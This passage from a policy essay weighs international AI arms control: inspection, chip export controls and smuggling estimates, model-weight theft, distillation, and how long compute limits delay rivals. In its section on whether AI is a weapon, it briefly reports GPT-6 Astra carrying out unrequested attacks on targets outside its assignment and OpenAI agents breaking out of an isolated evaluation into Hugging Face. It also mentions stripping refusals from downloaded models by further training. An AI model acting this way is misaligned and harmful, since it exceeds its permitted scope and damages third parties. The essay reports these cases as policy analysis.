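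The chemical case shows that widespread civilian use does not by itself rule out inspection. Companies can even come to want a treaty. Vaynman and Volpe note elsewhere that the US chemical industry stood to lose up to $600 million a year if it was shut out of the markets regulated by the convention. If their theory is right, the more serious obstacle to controlling AI is its spread through the armed forces, which are using it in logistics, intelligence analysis and targeting as well as weapons.

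They didn't include AI in their test, so their view of it is a prediction. They left out technologies that only enable or improve weapons, such as electricity and microprocessors, because governments would gain little from limiting these and their lack of treaties would have made the theory look stronger. In 2023 they expected efforts to control AI to face "insurmountable challenges". In a chapter for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), they call an IAEA for AI fundamentally flawed for foundation models, the large models that companies adapt to many purposes. They argue that inspectors checking such a model would probably need its algorithms, its training data and details of how its owner uses it.

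### A narrower target

The usual reply is that an AI regime could cover every training run above a certain size, whoever pays for it and whatever its purpose, so inspectors would not have to separate military from civilian systems. OpenAI's founders proposed something like this in 2023, and Acheson's advisers had applied the same logic to enrichment plants in 1946.

Such a rule would affect very few users. If the threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP, a model with 100 billion weights, trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would fall well below it. A hospital that adapted the finished model using a billion tokens of medical records would need another 6 × 100 billion × 1 billion, or 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is less than a hundred-thousandth of the threshold. A server with eight chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would finish the adaptation in about two days.

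Suppose electricity had spread through the economy just as it did, but a few very large generators could also make bombs. Governments would have licensed and inspected those generators, or perhaps put an international body in charge of them, and left wiring, motors and appliances to ordinary safety inspectors. The usefulness of electricity would have been a good reason not to restrict small generators, but not a reason to ignore the large ones. Nuclear power is close to this case, because a reactor is a very large generator that also makes plutonium. The non-proliferation regime monitors reactors, which produce 9% of the world's electricity, and does not cover the sources of the other 91%.

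Still, governments could limit their attention to the large generators only because small ones supplied the same electricity and could not make bombs. This is less true of AI, because the largest training runs tend to produce better models, which hospitals and firms want too. A cap on training runs would leave today's uses alone but slow the improvements that users expect. That is a real drawback, though it is easier to accept if the cap binds every country than if it leaves some permanently behind.

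Dangerous models may not stay above the threshold either. Klyman and Piliero see some promise in controlling who can build cutting-edge models, because building them takes so much computing power, but they observe that many models one generation behind are free to download. As methods improve, smaller training runs will also match what once took very large ones. A fixed threshold would then miss increasingly capable models, but repeatedly lowering it would eventually bring ordinary businesses under the controls.

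A narrow rule also reduces the problem of secrecy but doesn't remove it. A company's largest training run contains its most valuable commercial secrets, and it may share a data centre with military work. Vaynman and Volpe's objection would still largely apply unless inspectors could measure a run's size without seeing its contents.

Governments could instead target specific dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking or at making viruses. This would restrict even less, but the useful skill and the dangerous one are often the same. Finding a flaw in a program, for example, is the first step both in repairing it and in exploiting it. Developers have begun to give different customers different levels of access. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a public version that refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and Axios, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*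 (2026), reported that a small group of testers would get the full capability. This works while the company controls the model, but if anyone can download it, users can cheaply remove the refusals by training it further.

In their 2025 chapter, Vaynman and Volpe propose an alternative that is narrow in a different way. The leading states and AI companies would form a club to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Members might build military AI with special hardware, develop it on isolated networks or embed digital watermarks in it. Vaynman and Volpe call this an "AI cartel", though its main purpose would be to mark weapons rather than to withhold chips. Long-range rockets are the encouraging precedent. Military and civilian rockets used similar launch pads in the early 1960s, and talks on a missile freeze failed over inspections. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground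 silos, where they were easy to tell from space launchers, and arms control became easier. But the superpowers built silos to protect their missiles from attack. A watermark gives its owner no such protection, and a government that wanted to cheat could leave it out.

Rules about conduct avoid some of these problems because they don't require anyone to inspect a model. Klyman and Piliero cite the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restrained how warships behaved near one another without limiting the ships themselves. Trump and Xi's understanding in Shenzhen about human involvement in military decisions was also a rule about conduct. Vaynman and Volpe also recommend this approach for AI, but they concede that other states can respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

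### Whether AI is a weapon

Horowitz and Kahn add that AI "is not itself a weapon", and point to military uses such as software that helps commanders make decisions. They accept that AI might help unskilled people make weapons of mass destruction, but say it is uncertain whether this danger is real. They write that a larger supply of physics PhDs would also make such weapons easier to get, yet nobody regulates advanced degrees like weapons.

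Whether to control AI depends on how much of the work of causing harm it does, not on whether it is itself a weapon. Enriched uranium is not a weapon either, but the IAEA counts it by the gram because obtaining it is the hardest part of making a bomb. AI's share of the work looks quite different in biology and in computing.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial published in February 2026, is the best direct evidence on beginners in biology. Between June and August 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic code. They randomly assigned participants to work with leading AI models or with only the internet. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well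 within what chance would produce.

But with only nine successes in all, the trial could not have detected a modest effect. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, though this difference was also not statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have helped considerably or not at all.

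The result gives Horowitz and Kahn some support, since the models of mid-2025 did not give beginners the skills of virologists. It is weaker evidence about trained scientists or newer models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (2026) says that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", though the company judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Even with a model's help, someone has to do the laboratory work, and governments can also monitor the materials and equipment.

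An AI system can carry out a cyberattack itself. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) names GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level of cyber capability. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model completed an unrequested attack in 29.2% of runs by tampering with software used by targets outside its assignment. An earlier OpenAI model did so in 6.3% of runs.

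Those attacks were simulated, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents actually broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation that was supposed to be isolated. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part.

Vaynman and Volpe define a weapon as an object used to inflict injury or damage on an enemy, and they include tools for attacking computer networks. By that definition, an AI agent that a government sends to disable an enemy's network is a weapon, even if it runs on the same model as an agent that sorts a firm's invoices. Horowitz and Kahn's statement is therefore true of AI as a whole, as it is of electricity, but false of some systems that developers have already built. The comparison with physics degrees is not very reassuring either, because a university needs years to train each new physicist,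 while anyone with a capable model and enough chips can start a thousand copies the same day.

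## Excludability: whether AI chips can be withheld like enriched uranium

Horowitz and Kahn's second objection in their AI Frontiers essay is that AI has no input that an export cartel could withhold. This objection concerns excludability, or how far someone can deny a thing to the people they choose.

Economists call a good excludable if people can be kept from using it, and rival if one person's use leaves less for another. Fish in the open ocean are rival, since only one boat can catch each fish, but they are not excludable, because it is hard to keep other boats away. A film on a subscription service is excludable but not rival, since the company can withhold it from anyone who hasn't paid, while a million subscribers can watch it at once. A published method is neither, and in the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict one, the RSA encryption algorithm.

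Chips are both rival and excludable, as Sastry, Heim and colleagues explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Whoever holds a chip can unplug it or cut its network connection, and nobody else can use the same capacity while one customer is using it. Rivalry matters to a cartel because it limits the damage from a leak. A smuggler who gets a chip past customs has to take the same risk again to supply another, whereas a leaked file can be copied and may reach everybody.

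Excludability also depends on who is withholding what from whom. The United States can keep a large cluster of advanced chips from North Korea much more easily than from China, which has its own chip industry and far more money. Nuclear controls did not keep the bomb from China, which tested its first one in 1964, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty later accepted it as a nuclear power.

### What makes an input a choke point

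Governments can control a technology through one of its inputs if nobody can make the product without that input, nothing else does the same job, an excluded country cannot soon produce its own, the suppliers are few and cooperate, and officials can count it. An input that meets all five conditions is a choke point, though most real inputs meet them only to a degree.

| Condition | Enriched uranium | Advanced AI chips |
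|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Yes, unless the bomb-maker has plutonium | Yes for training frontier models, much less so for running a finished one |
| Hard to replace | Yes: plutonium is the only other material that bomb-makers have relied on | Partly: a developer can use more chips of a weaker kind, at greater cost |
| Hard to reproduce | Hard, but Pakistan, Iran and others built enrichment plants | Very hard at the leading edge, though China makes somewhat older designs |
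| Few suppliers, who cooperate | Several suppliers, with voluntary common guidelines | Single firms at some steps, but American policy changes often |
| Countable | Yes, by weight and enrichment, and radiation helps inspectors | Yes, by number and speed, but a chip emits no radiation |

Enriched uranium and AI chips are more alike than Horowitz and Kahn suggest when they write that nuclear technology depends on "finite, geographically concentrated raw materials". Uranium ore is common, but enriched uranium and plutonium have to be manufactured, and suppliers have mainly withheld the equipment and know-how for making them. Chips are also made from abundant material, using machines that very few companies can build. Some steps in chip production are even more concentrated than the supply of nuclear equipment. Sastry and colleagues report that some steps in the chip supply chain depend on a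 single company, while between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list.

Leaks also matter less for chips than for enriched uranium. A significant quantity of enriched uranium fits in a single crate, so a nuclear regime that loses one crate may have failed. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about a month on 100,000 chips, but 26 years on 300 smuggled ones. Chip controls can therefore keep most groups from training a frontier model despite a good deal of smuggling, although a few hundred chips are enough to run a model that someone else has trained.

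### Three companies

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips in AI data centres, using software from a handful of mostly Western firms. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them. To print the finest circuits, TSMC uses machines that project extreme ultraviolet light onto silicon. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds those machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Each finished chip is packaged with stacks of very fast memory, because slower memory would leave it idle much of the time.

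Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, at over 90%. In 2020 TSMC had about 90% of contract manufacturing for 10-nanometre and newer chips, and Samsung had the rest. ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. The figures for Nvidia and TSMC are from between 2020 and 2023, but in June 2025 Horowitz and Kahn still described both companies as dominant.

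Governments could also restrict AI chips without affecting phones, cars or ordinary computers. Sastry and colleagues estimate that in 2022 data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips produced. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang want governments to treat advanced AI chips "like we treat enriched uranium", by tracking them and keeping them from rogue actors.

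Horowitz and Kahn accept that production is concentrated, but they expect controls to fail anyway, because smugglers already get advanced chips into China on a large scale and Chinese companies can learn to make their own in time. The controls encourage this, since a Chinese firm that cannot buy from Nvidia becomes a customer for Nvidia's Chinese rivals. Sastry and colleagues concede much of this, and also expect excluded buyers to use larger numbers of weaker chips. The disagreement is therefore largely about how quickly and on what scale buyers can get around the controls, and there are now four years of evidence on both.

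### Smuggled chips

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales to China of the chips most relevant to AI and of advanced chipmaking equipment. It tightened the restrictions a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Smuggling seems to have been fairly limited at first but grew quickly.

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the AI research organisation Epoch AI, gives the most recent detailed estimate. It estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought chips into China with the combined computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, the company's leading chip of 2022. The 90% range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

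Epoch's researchers estimated total chip smuggling in two ways. First, they listed the chips that prosecutors and journalists say were smuggled, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. Second, they multiplied the number of black-market vendors in China by the amount each probably sells, which gave about 700,000. The two results are close, which is somewhat reassuring, but they are not fully independent because some of the same cases appear in both.

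The share of chip smuggling that is detected is largely a guess. Epoch puts it between 10% and 80%, so 100,000 detected chips would imply anywhere from 125,000 to a million smuggled ones. An earlier estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has the same weakness. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and that smuggled chips supplied between 1% and 40% of the training capacity China acquired that year, with a median of 10%.

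Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch's list of alleged diversions. In March 2026 US authorities arrested Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer, and two colleagues. According to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* (2026), prosecutors allege that the three sent servers containing Nvidia chips to China through intermediaries in Taiwan and Southeast Asia, and used false documents and dummy equipment to get past audits. The scheme allegedly involved $2.5 billion of servers, though Epoch notes that the indictment traces only $510 million worth to China.

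The other case is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found about 86,000. Nobody has shown publicly where the remaining roughly 50,000 went, and Epoch's model allows that none of them may have reached China.

Penalties have grown too. Fortune (2026) counted nearly $420 million in fines and forfeitures over twelve months for smuggling semiconductor technology to China. More than half came from Applied Materials, which had shipped $126 million of chipmaking equipment through a Korean subsidiary and paid twice that amount. But the total is small compared with a trade worth billions, and Chinese law doesn't prohibit selling the chips once they are in the country.

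Horowitz and Kahn were therefore right about the scale of smuggling, but the controls may still have an effect. Epoch reports that black-market chips can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and buyers have to gather them from many sellers. The median estimate of all the computing power smuggled through 2025 is only about as much as one leading American developer, xAI, had at the time.

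### Rented chips

Epoch counts only the chips inside China. Chinese companies have also rented time on chips in other countries, which requires no smuggling. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of advanced AI chips as data centres there served customers in China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Since 2023, American rules have forbidden exports to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but they did not specify whether renting to such a company counted. Many in the industry assumed that it didn't, but the Bureau of Industry and Security now maintains that the rules have always covered such rentals.

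The bureau made the prohibition explicit in November 2026, in a rule announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre if it knows that the centre will provide substantial computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. A foreign data centre also needs permission to start serving such customers with chips it already has, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, with an exemption for some American companies.

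The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which accounts for both a chip's speed and the precision of its arithmetic. This is roughly 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, 750 chips would need nearly eight months for a training run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and more than ten years for one of 10²⁶. The limit is low enough to prevent frontier training at any one site, and data centres that share work count as one. A company might still rent smaller amounts from many unconnected providers, which would be workable for running a finished model but poorly suited to training a large one.

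Rented chips are easier to control than sold chips in one respect. The owner can cut off a customer on the day the rules change, whereas nobody can recall a smuggled server. But the customer keeps any model it has already trained.

### Chips made in China

In the long run, how well the controls work depends on how soon China can do without foreign chips. In 2025 US officials estimated that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make at most about 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Analysts generally compare its best model at the time, the Ascend 910C, with Nvidia's H100, which was then about three years old. Even if each Huawei chip had equalled an H100, the year's output would have been less than half of the 480,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch estimates were smuggled into China in 2025.

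Manufacturing holds Huawei back more than design does. China has no supplier of extreme ultraviolet machines and had almost no domestic production of the fast memory that AI chips need. Chinese developers also rely heavily on Nvidia's programming tools. CNAS found that only two of the 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 had been trained on Chinese chips.

That evidence is more than a year old, and Chinese production may have grown considerably since. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes Chinese-made chips as dominating the home market by August 2026. However, domestic chips can dominate a market because the government keeps foreign chips out, so market share is poor evidence of chip quality or production capacity.

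It is also hard to say how far American controls caused China's effort to build an independent chip supply. As Horowitz and Kahn describe, the controls created an incentive by giving Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. But Sastry and colleagues point out that China was working towards an independent supply long before October 2022. Without the controls, it would probably have pursued the same goal more slowly while buying better chips.

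### Sales by permission

Some advanced chips reached China because governments allowed their sale. Allowing a sale may be a mistake, but it isn't evidence that the government couldn't have refused. Leakage does count against excludability, because the buyer gets something the supplier tried to withhold. Critics and supporters of chip controls often conflate the two, and much of the record since 2022 consists of permitted sales.

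In 2024 Nvidia introduced the H20, a chip designed to comply with the American export rules then in force. China imported almost $18 billion worth, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents on Epoch's figures, before Washington imposed a licence requirement in April 2025. Washington lifted the restriction that July, and China then restricted H20 imports.

The most ambitious American plan was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its final days in January 2025. It set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips, with easier terms for close allies. It would have been the closest thing yet to a global suppliers' regime, though a single government designed it. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule. Officials said it would have "stifled American innovation" and damaged diplomatic relations, according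 to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025).

The announcement did not repeal the Diffusion Rule, however, and the law firm Pillsbury (2026) pointed out that the rule was officially still in effect. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, decided that the statement about not enforcing the rule was itself legally a rule. The Commerce Department formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule only in November 2026, having never enforced it.

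Washington then began to allow better chips. After a meeting with Xi in 2025, Trump said that he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a more capable successor to the H100. The resulting regulation, in the Federal Register (2026), took effect on 15 January. It replaced a presumption that officials would refuse a licence with case-by-case review, and it attached conditions:

- The exporter has to certify that sales to China will not delay orders from American customers.
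- Shipments of a product to China can total at most half of what American customers have received.
- An independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips before export.
- The buyer has to screen its own customers, so that prohibited parties cannot use the chips remotely.

In *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the rule could allow exports of up to a million chips. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but about the same processing speed, so a million H200s would have exceeded Epoch's median estimate for all the chips that smugglers brought in through 2025.

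Li (2026) reports in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that by July more Chinese buyers had American licences for Nvidia's H200 chips, but deliveries were still negligible. Beijing admitted the first H200s in August under its own import licences. James reports that each company's American licence apparently covered up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland.

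In November, Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s remained in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, and that several big Chinese internet companies had received only around 10,000 each (cited in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*). On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that the company was no longer shipping the licensed chips to China, but gave no reason. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth to China in the previous quarter. For 600,000 chips, that would be only $4,000 each, a small fraction of the normal price, so either most of the stock came from other quarters' sales or the Reuters figure is too high.

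Washington never gave up control of the best products. It did not approve sales of Blackwell, the generation after the H200, and the H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's current Rubin chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. But a supplier that reverses its policy every year or so is a weak foundation for an international regime, because other countries have to decide whether to give up their own sales without knowing what Washington will allow next. Nuclear suppliers have made large exceptions too. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group allowed civilian nuclear trade with India, whose 1974 nuclear explosion had led to the group's creation, but only after all its members agreed.

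Beijing's refusal supports Horowitz and Kahn's point about substitution, since a government that expects to lose access to foreign chips has good reason to guarantee customers for its own manufacturers. But it also means that part of China's shortage is now Beijing's choice, so the shortage is no longer proof that American controls work, nor is China's progress with fewer chips proof that they don't.

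### How much time controls buy

A middle position is that chip controls delay others rather than stop them permanently. Sastry and colleagues suggest that controls may influence "not whether but *when*" others get a capability, and they list the idea among topics for further research. Horowitz and Kahn also accept a temporary delay but do not say how long it would last.

A rough calculation shows how long a shortage of chips would delay a country. Sastry and colleagues report that the computing power used in notable training runs doubled about every six months between 2010 and 2023. If that pace continues, and a country's largest training run grows in proportion to its total stock of chips, a country with half the computing power it would otherwise have had is about six months behind where it would have been. A country with a quarter is about a year behind. In general, the delay is about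 6 × log₂(R) months, where R is the computing power the country would have had divided by what it has.

Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up a third of China's total, so without smuggling China would have had two-thirds of that total. This makes R 1.5 and the delay about three and a half months. Epoch's full range for smuggling gives a delay of roughly two to seven months. Selling China a million H200s would have increased its stock of about two million H100-equivalents by half, giving up about another three and a half months of delay. Nobody knows how much the controls as a whole reduced China's stock, but if they left it with a tenth of the chips it would otherwise have had, the delay would be about 20 months.

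The actual delay could be shorter or longer than these numbers suggest. A country can shorten it by concentrating its best chips on one project, and better training methods let developers do more with the chips they have. But researchers with fewer chips can run fewer experiments, so they may find those methods later. The calculation still suggests that stopping all smuggling would delay China by months rather than years. A longer delay would have to come from China's difficulty in making its own advanced chips, so restrictions on manufacturing equipment may matter more than policing individual shipments.

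Even a short delay can be valuable if someone uses it well. Horowitz and Kahn mention extending a technological lead and gaining market share. Sastry and colleagues propose using the most powerful systems to build defences against what others will later be able to do with ordinary hardware. This would happen while governments can still oversee the chips behind those systems. For example, a developer might use a new model to find and repair flaws in widely used software before criminals have an equally good one. A few months would help, though many hospitals and power companies take longer than that to install a repair.

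Haydn Belfield wants to use export controls on chips to support an international agency. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), he argues that the United States and its allies will probably strengthen these controls over the coming years anyway. That would let them decide later whether to use their hold on chips to back an IAEA-like body. If this worked, countries would have an incentive they otherwise lack to accept AI inspections, because they could get chips in return.

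The H200 episode is discouraging for that plan. Washington offered China a large supply of chips on conditions far milder than international inspection, and Beijing left most of them in Hong Kong. Countries such as Indonesia and Brazil, which cannot make advanced chips and now need American licences to import them, would have more reason to accept Belfield's bargain. But they train few if any frontier models, and an agency could not pressure the United States, which trains many, by threatening to withhold American chips.

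## Whether trained models and methods can be withheld

A country that cannot buy enough chips to train a frontier model may still obtain a copy of one. Producing the weights takes the chips, but copying the finished weights costs almost nothing. The 100-billion-weight example model is a 200-gigabyte file, which would take about 27 minutes to transfer at one gigabit a second.

The kind of accounting that IAEA inspectors do would not reveal the theft of model weights, because copying a file leaves the original in place. If a thief takes 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, by contrast, an inspector who weighs the owner's stock will find it 25 kilograms short.

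AI companies also have more to lose than enrichment companies by refusing customers. An enrichment company sells to a limited number of power companies and gives up little business when it turns away a suspicious buyer. An AI company pays to train a model once and earns the money back by letting as many people as possible use it. When Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, objected in June 2026 to withdrawing a model that had been on sale for three days, it described a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

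### How models and methods get out

Methods spread largely because researchers publish them. In 2017 a group at Google described the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and most later language models, in a paper anyone could read. Leading companies now keep more of their methods to themselves, but engineers take what they know to new employers, and competitors who know only that an approach works can skip much of the trial and error.

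Export law has worked poorly against published methods before. The US government failed to suppress the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s, but for over a decade most people could make little use of it because home computers were too slow. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, which ran RSA on ordinary machines, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal investigators spent about three years examining whether he had exported a munition without a licence, then dropped the case in 1996. By then MIT Press had printed the program's source code as a book, because the export rules treated books more leniently than disks.

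Some companies let anyone download their model weights for free. This can help a developer that trails the market leaders win users and outside engineers, and the developer can still charge for running the model. One such company is a much bigger problem for a suppliers' cartel than one disloyal exporter of centrifuges, because it supplies everyone at once.

Theft and leaks can also spread models and methods without the owner's consent. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week somebody had posted them online for anyone to download. Employees can take methods too. In 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI computing systems. His case resembles that of Abdul Qadeer Khan, but Pakistan needed years to build an enrichment plant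 from the designs Khan took, whereas someone who steals finished weights needs only a suitable server to use them.

A developer could slow the theft of a model's weights by capping the data that leaves each server, since answers are small compared with weights. Sending 10,000 tokens (fragments of text) a second, at four bytes each, takes only 40 kilobytes a second. At that rate, the example model's file would take about 58 days to copy. The cap would not protect against an insider who can change it.

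Capping outgoing data does not prevent distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another. The developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the replies, and adjusts its own model until it gives similar ones, without ever seeing the stronger model's weights. Training the 100-billion-weight model on a million answers of 1,000 tokens each would take only a ten-thousandth of the computation used in its original training. However, the developer needs a fairly good model to begin with, and that model learns only what the questions draw out.

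Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories such as China's DeepSeek extract its models' abilities by training on the models' answers, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes. A provider can look for and close accounts that send suspicious numbers of questions. But the provider sells useful answers, and a competitor can train on the same answers that paying customers want.

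### How far behind the free models are

Because of all these channels, and because other developers do good work themselves, the best models anyone can download are only months behind the best that companies keep private. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that since January the leading open-weight models had trailed the leading closed ones by four months on average. The average gap was 8 points on its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. That is similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the gap between open and closed models at three months and about 7 points.

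*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares open and closed models on hacking alone. It finds that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. The tests covered specific cyber tasks and attacks on simulated networks, according to The Decoder.

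Epoch's two figures suggest a slightly widening gap and the institute's a narrowing one, but these don't conflict because they cover different skills and periods. An average over many tests can hide areas where open models do worse. For example, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly. Developers can also tune their models to well-known public tests, which would make an open model look closer to the frontier than it is in ordinary use.

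If these figures are roughly right, a company that keeps its weights secret can stop a given level of ability from becoming generally available for perhaps half a year. After that, a government under sanctions or a criminal can download a comparable model, and AISI warns that defenders now have less time to prepare. The value of a lead of some months depends on what its owner does with it.

The lag also depends on what companies choose to publish. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro come from Chinese developers. If Beijing decided to keep the best Chinese models private, the gap between open and closed models could widen quickly. A cartel to withhold model weights would therefore need China as a member, whereas American officials have used chip controls against China.

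### How long a limit on computing power lasts

If governments managed to keep every weight file secret, an excluded country would have to train its own models with the chips it had, but better methods would steadily reduce how many chips it needed.

Say that a dangerous capability takes C FLOP of training today, and that the excluded country can manage only C/R. If algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of e each year, then after t years the same capability takes C/eᵗ. (Here e is just the yearly factor, not the mathematical constant.) The limit stops working when the requirement has fallen to what the country has, which happens when eᵗ = R, so

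t = ln(R) / ln(e).

Researchers disagree widely about how fast efficiency improves. The usual reference is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, which examined more than 200 test results for language models released between 2012 and 2023. It estimated that the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months, so efficiency improved by a factor of nearly 3 a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and a different group of colleagues, put many tests on a single scale and estimated a factor of about 6 a year.

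Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, got much higher estimates in December 2025. Using models from 2023 to 2025, he measured how quickly the smallest training run that reached a given score had shrunk. The median across score levels was a factor of 16 a year, and an average weighted by his own judgement was about 60. He described the analysis as quick and said it might contain major mistakes.

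| Yearly gain in efficiency | Country has a tenth of the compute | A hundredth | A thousandth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 16 times | 0.8 years | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 60 times | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

Each further tenfold cut in the excluded country's computing power adds only a fixed delay, about two years at the slowest rate and under seven months at the fastest.

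The formula assumes that the excluded country's computing power stays the same, that it learns of new methods as soon as anyone does, and that efficiency improves at a steady rate. If its computing power doubles every year, the limit ends when (2e)ᵗ = R. With R = 100 and e = 3, the limit then lasts 2.6 years instead of 4.2. If the country instead gets every new method a year late, the limit lasts a year longer. Keeping methods secret therefore extends the limit by at most as long as they stay secret, which may not be long.

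The assumption of a steady rate is the weakest of the three. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that much of the gain between 2012 and 2023 came from changes that help large training runs far more than small ones, above all the switch to the transformer. A country restricted to small runs would then gain less from each new method than the usual averages suggest. Scher's rates may also be too high, because some of his small, efficient models were probably trained on the answers of larger ones. His figures may therefore combine gains from better methods with gains from this kind of training, known as distillation. A country that could not query the leading models would lose the gains from distillation.

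The observed lag of open models gives a rough check on the formula. If a developer is four months behind, its computing power should be the leader's divided by e^(1/3), which is about 70% of the leader's at the slowest rate and about a quarter at the fastest. Both are believable for a large Chinese company, though distillation and published methods would let a company with fewer chips keep up just as well. The short lag does not show that a developer could overcome a hundredfold shortage of computing power in months.

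A limit on computing power delays an excluded country from reaching a given capability, but the leading country keeps its advantage because it can use the same better methods with, say, a hundred times more chips. The limit therefore won't satisfy a government that wants to stop a particular capability, such as help with designing viruses, from ever spreading, but it may suit one that mainly wants to stay ahead. An excluded country also needs chips to run its model after training, and may not have enough to serve many users.

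The amount of uranium needed for a weapon is a more stable target for controls. In a small lump, too many neutrons escape through the surface and the chain reaction dies out. Designers can reduce the amount needed by compressing the uranium or surrounding it with a material that reflects neutrons back, but physics limits how far they can go. The IAEA has used 25 kilograms as its "significant quantity" for decades. If the requirement had fallen by a factor of three each year, it would have dropped below half a gram within ten years, and counting significant quantities would be pointless.

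Enriching uranium has become easier. Centrifuges use a small fraction of the electricity that older enrichment plants needed and are easier to hide, which helped Pakistan and Iran build their enrichment programs. So technical progress weakened nuclear controls too, but inspectors have never had to make yearly cuts to the amount of material they look for.

### The order of 12 June 2026

A company that runs its model on its own servers and sells only the outputs has more control over who uses it than a company that releases the weights. In June 2026 the US government tried to use that control to keep two models from foreigners.

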